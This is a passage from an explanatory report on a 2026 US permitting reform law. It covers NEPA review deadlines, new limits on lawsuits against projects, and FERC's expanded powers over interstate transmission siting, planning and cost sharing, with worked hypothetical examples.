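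The Act makes other Clean Water Act approvals last longer. A factory or power plant that discharges from a pipe needs a permit under section 402, and the substitute doubled the term of these permits from five years to ten. Regulators will have fewer chances to tighten the limits as treatment improves. The change will make little difference in the states that already let expired permits run on for years.

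The Act limits how long the review of a dredge-and-fill permit for wetlands and streams can take. The substitute also doubled the term of the Corps's roughly 60 general permits to ten years and wrote several of them into law, including those for oil and gas pipelines and for roads and railways. Developers who use a general permit avoid an individual one, which is a large saving for a pipeline with hundreds of small stream crossings.

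### Historic places

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act used to require a review of almost any federal project, permit or grant that could affect a historic place. The 2026 law limits the types of project that trigger this review.

The sponsors had planned larger changes to the procedure that would have weakened state and Tribal preservation offices. According to Bookbinder, the substitute dropped most of these changes. It still let a federal agency proceed if "other considerations outweigh the consideration of historic preservation", a phrase it did not define. Agencies already made the final decision. The larger change is that courts would presumptively not review it, which gives an agency less reason to negotiate over a different route.

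### What changes for each kind of power plant

Some provisions apply only to certain energy sources. The details below come from the U.S. Senate's November substitute unless the table names another version.

| Source | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Gas | Longer discharge permits for plants; easier approval of pipeline upgrades and stream crossings |
| Nuclear | New hearing procedures, rules for licensing uranium enrichment, and deadlines for certain facilities |
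| Geothermal | No federal permit on certain land; a 60-day limit on federal drilling permits (September bill) |
| Hydropower | Limits on the conditions attached to licenses; a licensing program for small projects (September bill) |
| Solar and onshore wind | Faster permitting on federal land |
| Offshore wind | Separate sections on offshore energy and its transmission |

The law helps gas plants mostly by speeding up approval of their pipelines. A plant on private land often needs no NEPA review, and the substitute's table of contents lists no section on air permits for power plants.

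Lawmakers added the nuclear provisions late, as the September bill had no nuclear licensing title. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had to hold a hearing before permitting a reactor's construction, even if nobody objects, and the industry has wanted to simplify that step.

Geothermal developers have complained for years that they face more reviews than oil and gas drillers, who do similar work and have had their own NEPA exclusion since 2005. The September version of the bill would exempt low-disturbance exploration from further environmental review, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' fact sheet, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*.

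According to the Institute for Progress, the law limits the conditions, such as fish passages, that agencies can impose on a hydropower license, and it allows routine maintenance. A dam also needs state water certification under section 401, so the changes to that section may matter as much to its owner.

### A geothermal plant in Nevada

Suppose a company holds a geothermal lease on federal land in Nevada and applies on 1 March 2027 to drill test wells. Under the old rules, assume the Bureau of Land Management takes the full year for an environmental assessment of the wells, then two years for an impact statement on the plant and another 120 days to issue permits for the production wells. Under the new rules, assume the test wells are exempt from review and the 60-day limit from Heinrich's fact sheet applies to each drilling permit. The tests take six months in both cases.

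| Step | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies to drill test wells | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Bureau permits the test wells | 1 March 2028 | 30 April 2027 |
| Company applies to build the plant | 1 September 2028 | 30 October 2027 |
| Bureau finishes the impact statement | 1 September 2030 | 30 October 2029 |
| Bureau permits the production wells | 30 December 2030 | 29 December 2029 |

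The company saves a year, with ten months coming from skipping the first review and two from the faster drilling permits at the end. If the plant's impact statement also had a one-year deadline, the company would finish in December 2028 and save two years. It would save less time on the smallest test wells, because the Bureau had already exempted some geothermal exploration under its own rules.

### How much delay do reviews cause?

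NEPA reviews can be slow. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that agencies took an average of 4.5 years to go from announcing a study to making a decision, based on impact statements from 2010 to 2018. The median was 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six. The Council's later figures put the median at a little over two years by 2024.

The 2023 deadlines probably explain little of that decline. Agencies had usually begun the impact statements they finished in 2024 before the deadlines existed, and the first statements subject to the two-year limit were not due until mid-2025. By then, the Council had also rescinded its government-wide NEPA rules, and the Supreme Court had told judges to defer to agencies on the content of their studies. In April 2025, the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that allowed about 14 days for an assessment and 28 for an impact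 statement. These covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal and hydropower projects, but not wind or solar.

It is hard to tell what the deadlines achieved by themselves. The emergency procedures also show that an administration can move much faster than the law requires when it favors a project. For the energy sources this administration favors, the Act may do more to set a minimum speed for future presidents than to speed up the current one.

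The law professor David Adelman found that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar farms built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full NEPA impact statement or a comparable federal permit. In a 2023 survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, large wind and solar developers named local zoning rules, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes of delay and cancellation. The Act addresses grid connections but does not change county zoning.

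Even when NEPA applies, the environmental study may not be the main cause of delay. John Ruple and colleagues examined more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions in a 2022 article and attributed many delays to small budgets, staff turnover, slow answers from applicants and the requirements of other laws. A deadline may lead a manager to prioritize a late file, but it can't replace a biologist who has left. The Act doesn't accept understaffing as an excuse, which looks risky after the federal workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025.

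The substitute included a fund for improving permitting, an authorization of money for endangered species work and a section on FERC staffing. But Congress has to pass a separate spending law to provide the money it authorizes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Congress must both authorize and provide the money if it wants permitting done well. It expects the transmission planning provisions to speed up clean energy but doubts that the NEPA deadlines will do as much as their supporters hope.

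The Act will probably make the biggest difference to pipelines, long power lines and plants on federal land. A solar farm on private land will gain little from the NEPA changes.

### What communities and Tribes could lose

Opponents of a project often need months to learn about it, raise money and find experts. Bookbinder argues that shorter reviews will cut into this time, and considers this one of the NEPA changes that will matter most in practice. A developer may see those months as the delay Congress meant to remove, but residents also use them to point out things the agency has missed, such as a drinking water well or a road that floods every spring.

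Critics also expect agencies to put less effort into their studies, because the Act limits what a court can do about a bad one. Bookbinder suggests that an agency could get away with a two-page impact statement for a coal plant in a poor neighborhood. Arnold & Porter's lawyers disagree, arguing that agencies will still need NEPA studies to defend their permits under other laws, most of which keep their usual court remedies. That is a good argument for projects that need several permits, but a weaker one for projects whose worst effects, such as truck traffic or noise, no other federal law covers.

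The sponsors reply that the Act keeps the important safeguards. In a September fact sheet, Heinrich promised faster construction "while protecting important environmental review and historic preservation processes". The Institute for Progress notes that the bill wrote public comment into NEPA itself. This gives the public some protection, because the Council had repealed its rules in 2025, including the main government-wide requirement to seek comments on draft impact statements.

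Section 106 is one of the main laws that require federal agencies to consult Tribes about sacred places outside reservations. Heinrich secured consultation at each step of a historic preservation review, and the substitute added grants for Tribal preservation officers. But the Act also reduces the number of projects that need such a review, so Tribes may have more say in the reviews that still happen but be consulted on fewer projects.

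Transferring authority to states can also create problems for Tribes. The federal government deals with Tribes government to government, partly because it has duties to them under treaties and federal law. A state that takes over an endangered species consultation may have no comparable duty, and some states have long histories of conflict with Tribes over water and fishing rights. Interior could require states to consult Tribes as a condition of any transfer.

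The law scholars said the bill's history gave little reason to trust its promises of consultation. The country's 575 federally recognized Tribal Nations had about two days to read the 494-page substitute before the Senate's first vote.

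## How does the law limit lawsuits against projects?

Opponents of a project can still sue over a poor environmental review, but the Act gives them 150 days to file instead of up to six years. They must also have raised the problem during the public comment period. If they win, the court can order the agency to correct its review but can't use the NEPA violation as grounds to stop the project.

### How a challenge worked before the Act

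NEPA has no provision for lawsuits, so opponents sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's decision challenge it in court. They also need standing under the Constitution, which means the decision has caused them an injury, or will soon, that a court could remedy. Disliking pipelines is not enough, but a rancher whose well might run dry would normally qualify.

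In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency's decision was lawful. For an environmental impact statement, the court usually asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring an important effect. Waters (2026) explains in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision about the project.

The old time limit comes from 28 U.S.C. 2401(a), which allows six years from the date the right to sue "first accrues". In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the right accrues when an agency's decision injures the person suing, which can be years after the agency made it. News reports disagree about the old limit, and Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) put it at five years, citing the news agency UPI.

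Some projects already had much shorter limits. Congress had allowed 150 days to sue over highway and transit projects, and two years for large projects in FAST-41, a federal fast-track program. Opponents of an interstate gas pipeline had 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider its approval, then 60 days after FERC's answer to go to court.

If the opponents won, the court usually canceled the permit, a remedy called vacatur. It could also choose remand without vacatur, which left the permit in force while the agency corrected its error. Judges weighed how serious the error was against the disruption that canceling the permit would cause. A court could also issue an injunction, an order to stop work. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies until the final ruling, opponents had to show that they would probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also considered the public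 interest and the harm an injunction would cause the other side.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows the difference between these remedies. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared an impact statement before letting the pipeline cross under a reservoir near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The judge canceled the pipeline's easement and ordered the company to empty the pipe. In 2021 an appeals court upheld the cancellation but let the oil keep flowing, reversing the shutdown order because the judge had not made the findings an injunction requires.

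### What the Supreme Court had already changed

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court canceled the approval in 2023, partly because the Board had not studied the effects of more drilling and refining. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent.

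The Court narrowed what a review must cover and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on a study's scope and level of detail. It added that a flawed study does not necessarily justify canceling an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better study. Waters reports that FERC later changed one of its environmental analysis requirements and cited the decision as one of its reasons.

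The September bill wrote the deference standard into NEPA itself, according to Bookbinder's October memo. ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by Democratic staff of the two Senate committees behind the bill, lists no change that removes or weakens the standard. A later Supreme Court could overrule *Seven County*, but it would have to apply a standard that Congress had enacted. The Act also restricts remedies much more than *Seven County* did, because the Court left judges free to cancel a permit in a serious case.

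### The 150-day limit

The new 150-day limit applies to any suit filed on or after 3 December 2026, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). If so, it also covers older permits. A permit granted on 1 June 2026 was already 185 days old at the signing, so opponents who had expected to have years to sue would be too late. A judge might hesitate to enforce a deadline that passed before the law was signed.

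Joule Post considers the time limit the sharpest change in the law, because under the old rules a suit filed in year five or six could still stop a project. Bookbinder is less troubled by it. In his October memo, he points out that groups already involved in a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue, and normally file as soon as they can. They need only a one-page petition to start a case in an appeals court, and their detailed arguments aren't due until months later.

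Bookbinder is probably right about organized groups, which have good reason to sue before construction begins. The shorter time limit will mostly hurt people who learn about a project late, such as a family that first hears of a power line when the surveyors arrive.

### Who can sue, and where

People can now sue only over issues they raised themselves in public comments. Under the old rules, a person with standing could sue over any issue that someone had raised. If a fishing club commented on river temperatures and a neighborhood group commented on noise, the club cannot sue over the noise, even if the neighbors run out of money.

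Bookbinder thinks this rule's only purpose is to restrict lawsuits, because the agency had a chance to respond to the issue no matter who raised it. He knows of similar requirements only in the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act, where he says they have become a "gotcha". The rule does encourage people to tell the agency about a problem while it can still fix it. But small groups will need to file long comments on every possible flaw, which is easier for groups with lawyers.

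The November substitute softened the rule slightly. ENR and EPW Democrats explain that the rule does not apply to projects whose comment periods took place before enactment.

People who sue must also allege "direct harm", a term the September bill did not define. Bookbinder expects conservative judges to use it to narrow standing further. For example, a hiker who visits a valley twice a year might have had standing under the old test, but a court could now decide that damage to the view does not harm the hiker directly.

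Most NEPA cases used to begin in a district court, and the loser could then appeal. NEPA cases now begin in a federal court of appeals, which removes a stage. Under the substitute, the D.C. Circuit hears cases about agency regulations, projects with no physical location, and projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act. Other NEPA cases go to the appeals court for the region where the project is located.

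Skipping the district court could save a year or more in a case that would have been appealed anyway. But attorneys warned that the change was no "silver bullet" for faster results, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*. The Act sets deadlines for agencies and for people who sue, but apparently none for judges to rule, so a busy court could still take long to decide a case.

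### What a court can still order

Under section 1110 of the bill, a court that found a NEPA violation could only "remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction" (quoted in Sankar 2026, *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*). The agency must redo the flawed analysis, but the permit stands and construction can continue. By the time the agency finishes, the developer may already have filled the wetland or cleared the forest.

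A court also cannot grant a preliminary injunction based on a possible NEPA violation alone. It can still grant one under another law, such as the Endangered Species Act. The September bill made those injunctions harder to get too, by requiring a "substantial likelihood" of success instead of a likelihood.

Some supporters argued that the Democratic negotiators had quietly kept injunctions available through the Administrative Procedure Act, which the bill did not amend. Sankar, an Earthjustice executive who once defended NEPA cases for the Justice Department, expects courts to reject this argument. Sankar's reading is more convincing because every NEPA suit already relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the supporters' reading would leave the ban on injunctions with almost no effect.

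Sankar also argues that a corrected study cannot lead to a different permit, because the permit certainty rules restrict changes to permits already issued. This is less clear, because Earthjustice (2026), in its analysis of the substitute, notes an exception that lets the government act in response to court decisions, even when the court has not specifically ordered a change. An agency that lost in court might therefore be able to revise the permit if it wanted to, but it could also redo the study and leave the permit unchanged.

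The substitute also limited lawsuits under laws other than NEPA. Bookbinder explains that a court that found a defect in a section 404 wetlands permit could order the Corps to fix it only if the defect posed an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. The slow loss of a marsh might not qualify. Earthjustice says the substitute also removed effective court remedies under the National Historic Preservation Act. For projects in the FAST-41 program, the substitute shortened the two-year deadline for filing lawsuits, but only for approvals announced after the law took effect.

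An agency's internal appeals process may offer another way to pause a project. Before the Act, an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval of the first data center on federal land, in Nevada. The board found that environmental groups would probably prove a NEPA violation, because officials had relied on a review written for a solar plant, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Under the Act, a court could not halt the data center for that reason alone. The new limits on courts may not bind the board, because it isn't a court, although permit certainty could still restrict it.

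### Two flaws in a gas plant's review

If the Bureau of Land Management approves a gas plant on federal land on 1 March 2027, and the 150 days run from that date, the last day to sue is 29 July. In this example, a local group whose members live near the site commented on air pollution and groundwater during the review.

On day 100 (9 June), the group discovers that the Bureau used the wrong wind data and underestimated pollution at a nearby school. On day 200 (17 September), it discovers that the study left out a dozen drinking water wells.

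| Flaw | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wind data, day 100 | The group can sue in district court and ask the judge to cancel the approval or halt construction | The group has 50 days left to petition the appeals court, which can only order the Bureau to correct the study |
| Missing wells, day 200 | The group has the same options, with more than five years left | The group is 50 days too late to start a NEPA case |

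The group might still be able to raise the second flaw if it had already sued over the first. It could have filed a short petition by 29 July and then included the missing wells in its detailed arguments, if those were not yet due. Lawyers will probably respond to the new deadline by petitioning early against any project that worries their clients and looking for more flaws afterward. That could mean more lawsuits, at least at first.

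If the group had never commented on groundwater, it could not sue over the wells even on day 100. Other laws may still allow a lawsuit. For instance, the Clean Air Act lets residents sue the operator if the plant later pollutes more than its air permit allows.

### How often do people sue, and how long does it take?

John Ruple and Kayla Race studied 1,499 NEPA cases from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents sued over about one in 450 federal decisions. But most of the decisions in that estimate were categorical exclusions for minor work, such as repairing a trail.

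Large energy projects often face lawsuits. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson at Stanford examined 355 major energy and transportation projects for which agencies completed environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court. The rates were higher for several kinds of energy project: nearly two-thirds for solar, half for pipelines, 38% for wind and 31% for transmission lines.

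A study published in July 2025 by Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents had challenged nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full impact statements, as Joule Post reports. The two studies' solar figures are far apart, perhaps because few solar projects need a full statement, so a handful of cases can change the result. Both studies still show that lawsuits are common when a wind or solar project needs a full statement.

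The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the institute calculated an average delay of 3.9 years. That figure probably overstates the delay, because it covers the whole period from the publication of the review to the end of the appeal, and some developers keep building during that time. The sample also leaves out cases that ended in district court, which tend to finish sooner.

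Resources for the Future found that projects opponents challenged in court took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. The lawsuits may not have caused the whole 15-month difference, since opponents are more likely to sue over large or controversial projects, which often have other problems.

Even if the lawsuits caused the whole difference and the Act eliminated it, wind projects with a full impact statement would save an average of 7.5 months, because opponents challenge only half of them. Solar projects would save an average of about five months. Fewer than 5% of wind and solar farms need such a review or a comparable federal permit, so the average saving across all wind farms would be at most about 11 days.

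The Act will save some projects much more. Joule Post gives the example of a 500-megawatt solar plant that costs $845 million and earns nothing for an extra 15 months. This example overstates the loss if the suit is filed before construction, when the developer has spent only a fraction of the money. But lenders may now be willing to finance such a plant while a NEPA case is pending, because the court cannot cancel its permit over the environmental review. Earlier financing could save more time than the shorter filing deadline.

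Supporters hope agencies will also save time by writing shorter studies, now that a judge can't cancel a project over a missing detail. But agencies lost or partly lost about three in ten of the energy cases in the Breakthrough sample, so some lawsuits identified real legal errors.

Bookbinder concedes that the ban on vacatur, the cancelling of permits by courts, changes less than it might seem. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits, particularly after *Seven County*, because an agency that redoes its study will usually approve the same project again. If he is right, the Act will save less time than its supporters expect, and it will also deprive opponents of fewer court victories that could have changed a project.

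### Does the Act "eliminate judicial review"?

A court can still hear a NEPA case, rule that the agency broke the law and order it to correct its study. The House Democratic leaders claimed otherwise, but taken literally, their claim is wrong. The U.S. Senate's November substitute had a section titled "Judicial review" for NEPA and another for endangered species.

The law scholars made a more accurate charge in their November letter to senators, which titled one objection "No Remedy for a Proven Violation." A ruling that arrives after a developer has filled a wetland does very little for someone who wanted to save it. The House leaders were also close to the truth in a few situations. A person who never commented generally cannot bring a NEPA case, and under the substitute, courts would presumptively not review an agency's decision to put other considerations ahead of a historic place.

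The sponsors have mostly defended the bill in general terms. None of the four discussed the limits on lawsuits when they released the substitute, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Lee came closest, complaining that the permitting system "leaves too much uncertainty" for people trying to build. The Democratic sponsors' staff could point to the exception for earlier comment periods, but that exception will matter less each year. Arnold & Porter offers a better answer, arguing that agencies still need sound studies to defend permits under other laws, but the new limits on wetlands cases weaken that argument.

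### Lawsuits against clean energy

The limits apply to suits against wind farms, solar plants and power lines as well as gas pipelines. Residents who oppose a wind farm over its noise or its effect on birds also have 150 days to bring a NEPA case, and they can't use one to get its permit canceled. Wind and solar developers could benefit as much per project as gas companies, given how often opponents sue over wind and solar projects with full impact statements.

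Interstate gas pipeline companies will gain mainly from the ban on vacatur. The new deadline and the move to appeals courts will help them little, because the Natural Gas Act already required opponents to act quickly and begin in those courts. Solar developers on federal land will gain from all three changes.

But environmental groups also used NEPA suits to slow down coal mines, oil drilling and gas pipelines, and Sankar expects the administration to use the limits to approve many more of them. A clean energy company also needs a permit before protection from lawsuits can help it. If an agency delays its decision, the developer can sue to enforce the deadline. In their letter to the House, the law scholars object that residents have no matching right to get a court to pause a project over a violation of environmental review or historic preservation law.

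## How does the law change the approval and funding of transmission lines?

A developer can now ask FERC to approve an interstate power line that a state has refused or left undecided for a year, even where the Energy Department has not designated a corridor. The Act also requires neighboring regions to plan lines together and creates a federal framework for sharing the cost. The Act is the most ambitious attempt in decades to speed up the construction of high-voltage lines, according to *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the bill, called its transmission provisions "strong and necessary".

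### Why long lines are hard to build

Every state on a transmission line's route must approve it, and sometimes local and Tribal governments must too. Critics complain that this lets one state block a project its neighbors want. Defenders reply that states should be free to judge a project by their own citizens' interests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026) explains.

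Voters can also object. In November 2021, Maine's voters rejected a line meant to carry hydropower from Quebec to New England, according to E&E News' *Power lines are infrastructure bill's big climate win*. The developer finished the line only after winning in court.

Regions also plan separately, which the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes as one of the main barriers to a more resilient grid. Since 2011 FERC has required neighboring regions to coordinate, but each still judges a shared line by its own tests. Suppose a line costs $1 billion and would save customers $700 million in each of two regions. The line is worth building, but a region that weighs only its own savings against the full cost would reject it.

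Dividing the cost of a new line among states is also difficult. A line usually lowers prices where the power arrives, but it can raise them where the power is generated, because local plants gain other buyers. It also makes blackouts less likely over a wide area, and nobody can divide that benefit exactly by state. Each state has a reason to understate its benefit, because admitting to a large one means paying a large share of the cost.

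In 2023 the Atlantic Council's *The debt-ceiling permitting deal misses the real problems* put the average time for this process at five to ten years. The head of a renewable energy trade group, quoted in Daily Energy Insider's *U.S. House passes energy bill with permitting reform*, put it at "well over a decade" from the project's announcement.

### SunZia, 2006 to 2026

SunZia is a transmission line about 550 miles long that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona and California. Its developers began planning it in 2006 and applied to the Bureau of Land Management for a right-of-way in 2008. The Bureau approved a route in January 2015, after a long dispute with the Defense Department over towers near the White Sands missile range.

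Arizona approved the line in 2016. New Mexico's utility commission refused it in 2018, partly because the developers had not settled the exact route. The developers later moved part of the line, which required a second federal study. New Mexico approved the line in 2022, and the federal government approved the new route for what Newsday called a "multibillion-dollar" line on 18 May 2023. Construction began that September. In January 2024, two Tribes and two conservation groups sued over the line's path through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. The project went through nearly two decades of permitting and legal challenges before it could deliver power, according to St. John.

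A stronger FERC would have removed only part of the delay to SunZia, which Heinrich often cites as proof that the old process was broken. The developers could have taken New Mexico's refusal to FERC, but FERC could not have granted the right-of-way across the Bureau's land or settled the dispute over the missile range. For a line like this, the new deadlines for federal reviews may matter more than FERC's power to override a state.

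### How much the country builds

Transmission lines of 345 kilovolts or more carry bulk power over long distances. US developers completed 322 miles of these lines in 2024, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. That was about four-fifths below the 2010 to 2014 average of about 1,700 miles a year.

About 10,300 projects were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They included nearly 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage, well above the combined capacity of all the power plants now operating in the country. Developers will not build all of it. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019, they had built only 13% by the end of 2024. Some developers were never serious about building, while others withdrew because the grid upgrades they would have had to pay for cost too much. A bigger grid would help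 with the second problem.

In *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), the research firm Rhodium Group modeled the bill as introduced in September. The firm projects that the bill would nearly triple the average rate of building lines between regions, compared with the last decade or more. Developers built few such lines in that period, so the increase is from a low base. The projection also depends on rules that FERC has not yet written.

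### The old federal override

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 first allowed FERC to approve some transmission lines without state approval, by adding section 216 to the Federal Power Act. Energy lawyers call this power "backstop siting authority" because FERC can use it only after the states have had a chance to act.

The Energy Department had to study congestion on the grid every three years. It could then designate "national interest electric transmission corridors" in the congested areas, and FERC could approve a line inside one if a state had withheld approval for more than a year. FERC also had to find that the line would:

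- carry electricity in interstate commerce
- serve the public interest
- significantly reduce congestion and protect or benefit consumers
- fit national energy policy and strengthen energy independence
- make as much use of existing towers as was reasonable and economical

Two court decisions made FERC's power to approve transmission lines in place of states almost useless. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a state that had refused a line had not "withheld" approval, so a state could block FERC by rejecting the line before the deadline. In 2011 another court threw out the Energy Department's first two transmission corridors because the department had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects.

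Congress fixed the first problem in the 2021 infrastructure law, which let FERC also act when a state had refused a line, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025) explains. The law also let the Energy Department designate corridors without congestion if new lines there would improve the delivery of "firm or intermittent energy", according to E&E News. But FERC could still act only within a designated corridor. By the time President Biden left office in January 2025, the department had narrowed its list to three candidates and designated none of them.

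### When FERC can now approve a line

The Act removes the corridor as a precondition for a federal permit. Under the September bill, the Energy Department would still study congestion, but it could choose whether to designate areas, and any designation would be for public financing. The bill set its own criteria for which lines could get a federal permit, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank that promotes public investment. Heinrich's fact sheet, from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, describes the permits as being for "major interstate power lines". States would keep authority over lines that stay within their borders.

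The developer still has to go to the states first. According to St. John's description of the bill that Congress passed, the developer can turn to FERC if a state has neither approved nor denied the line after a year. The developer can probably also turn to FERC if a state refuses the line, because FERC could already act on refusals under the 2021 law, and Orrick describes the Act as extending that power beyond the corridors.

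| | 2005 law | After 2021 | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where FERC can act | Inside a federal corridor | Inside a federal corridor | Inside or outside a corridor |
| State undecided after a year | FERC can approve | FERC can approve | FERC can approve |
| State refuses | FERC cannot approve | FERC can approve | FERC can approve |
| When FERC can start work | After the state's year | After the state's year | During the state's review (September bill) |

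The change in the last row could save a lot of time. In 2024 FERC considered starting its own process while a state was still reviewing a line, but kept the one-year wait after states objected. Suppose a developer applies to a state on 1 March 2027, the state never decides, and FERC needs two years for its own review. FERC would finish in March 2030 under the old practice, but could finish in March 2029 if it started on the same day as the state.

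However, a federal permit triggers a NEPA review, which a line across private land might otherwise avoid. A utility will also hesitate to bypass the state commission that sets its rates. Independent developers, which don't depend on a state commission for their income, will probably seek federal permits more often. FERC's power to issue these permits may work best as a threat, since a commission that knows FERC can step in has more reason to negotiate over the route than to refuse. The hammer image in DiGangi (2026), *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*, fits this use of the power.

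### Taking private land

Under section 216, a company with a FERC permit can use eminent domain, which means taking private land for a public purpose in return for payment. It must first try to agree on a price with the owner. If they can't agree, the company can go to federal or state court, where the owner is entitled to the land's fair market value, plus compensation for any loss in value to the owner's remaining land. The company usually takes an easement, so a farmer keeps the field but has to work around the towers.

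The 2021 law added the condition that FERC must find that the company made good-faith efforts to deal with landowners early in the process. The section has never allowed companies to take land that belongs to a state or the federal government.

The Act affects landowners along a line mainly by allowing many more lines to qualify for a FERC permit. Before, a state's refusal of a line usually protected landowners too, because the company had no other way to force a sale. Landowners who want to challenge FERC's environmental review must now go to the D.C. Circuit in Washington rather than a court near their land.

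### Planning across regions

Planning determines which transmission lines are proposed. FERC's Order 1920, issued in May 2024, requires grid operators and utilities to plan at least 20 years ahead and update those plans at least every five years. They must test the plans against at least three future scenarios and count seven kinds of benefits, including lower fuel costs and fewer outages in extreme weather. They must also have a method for dividing the cost of the lines they choose.

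The order covers planning inside a region. It made small changes to how neighboring regions coordinate but didn't require them to produce a joint plan. In 2023, Congress had considered a proposal to require every grid to be able to exchange at least 30% of its demand with others, but the debt limit law replaced it with a two-year study, Business Insider reported. The industry's reliability organization finished the study in November 2024 and recommended 35 gigawatts of additional transfer capacity.

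The Act makes interregional planning mandatory. According to Heinrich's fact sheet on the September bill, planners would have to consider where new lines are needed and how much electricity people will use. For a line between two regions, this should mean adding up the benefits on both sides before deciding whether the line is worth the money. In the $1 billion example above, planners would count $1.4 billion in savings.

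A statute is also harder to overturn than an agency's order. Several states and utilities challenged Order 1920 in court, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The World Resources Institute, a research organization, supported the 2024 Senate bill partly because it would have put FERC's authority over interregional planning beyond that kind of challenge. In Lala's view, the most important feature of the 2026 bill is that it gives FERC "more statutory cover" for aggressive decisions.

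Still, the planning requirement does not oblige regions to build any lines. They could meet it by producing a report that leads to no projects, and FERC's rules will have to prevent that.

### Squeezing more from existing lines

The quickest gains may come from existing lines. The new NEPA exemption for reconductoring, which means replacing a line's wires, should help utilities install advanced wires that carry more power on the same towers. A 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that using them widely could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035, as St. John notes.

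The September bill also required "grid-enhancing technologies". One example is a sensor that measures wind and temperature along a line. Cold, windy weather cools the wires, so they can safely carry more power than the fixed limit many operators use all year.

### Who pays

A permit does little to get a transmission line built if no one has agreed to pay for the line. Josh Harder, a California Democrat in the House, told DiGangi that cost sharing was "by far probably the most important part of this bill".

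SunZia avoided this problem because it is a merchant line, whose owner recovers the cost from the companies that use it. Most line owners instead recover the cost through regulated transmission rates. FERC and the courts have long applied a "beneficiary pays" principle to these rates, under which each group's share of the cost must be at least roughly in line with its share of the benefits, and those who gain nothing should not pay. The principle has worked reasonably well within regions, but no one could impose a division of costs between regions unless both sides agreed on a method.

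Lala reports that the September bill created a federal framework for cost allocation, alongside the one for permits. Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies told St. John that earlier reforms had not dealt with planning, permitting and payment together. A line can fail at any of the three. The 2005 and 2021 laws gave developers a route to a permit but did not settle who would pay for the line, while Order 1920 addressed payment but largely left out permitting.

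### A line across three states

The figures in this example are invented. A 400-mile line costs $2.4 billion and carries wind power from State A, through State B, to a large city in State C. Planners estimate what each state's customers would gain over the life of the line.

| | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of line | 160 | 180 | 60 | 400 |
| Benefit from cheaper power | $200 million | $100 million | $2,100 million | $2,400 million |
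| Benefit from fewer outages | $600 million | $100 million | $900 million | $1,600 million |
| Total benefit | $800 million | $200 million | $3,000 million | $4,000 million |
| Share of benefit | 20% | 5% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of cost | $480 million | $120 million | $1,800 million | $2,400 million |

Every state gains more than it pays. State B, for example, pays $120 million and gains $200 million. If the states had split the cost by mileage, State B would have owed 45% of it, or $1,080 million, and its commission would have been right to refuse.

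The outcome depends heavily on which benefits the planners count. If they ignored outages, State A's payment would fall from $480 million to $200 million and State C's would rise to $2,100 million. Every state would then appear to pay exactly what it gained, so the planners might well drop the line. State A therefore has a reason to argue that outages are too uncertain to count, but only if the line would still be built.

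### What FERC has to write

Federal agencies have two years to rewrite their rules, and FERC has the most to do "by far", according to Heatmap News' *BAAJA Is Now Law. Here’s What Happens Next* (2026). Counted from the signing, the two years end on 3 December 2028. Other deadlines are earlier. For example, the Council on Environmental Quality has 60 days, until early February 2027, to publish standards for a government-wide digital permitting system.

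FERC's main tasks follow from Lala's summary of the September bill and the headings of the November substitute:

| Subject | What FERC will have to settle |
|---|---|
| Federal permits | How developers apply while a state is still reviewing a line |
| Interregional planning | How often regions plan together and how far ahead they look |
| Cost allocation | Which benefits count and how to measure them |
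| Consolidated planning | How to combine studies of new power plants with plans for new lines |
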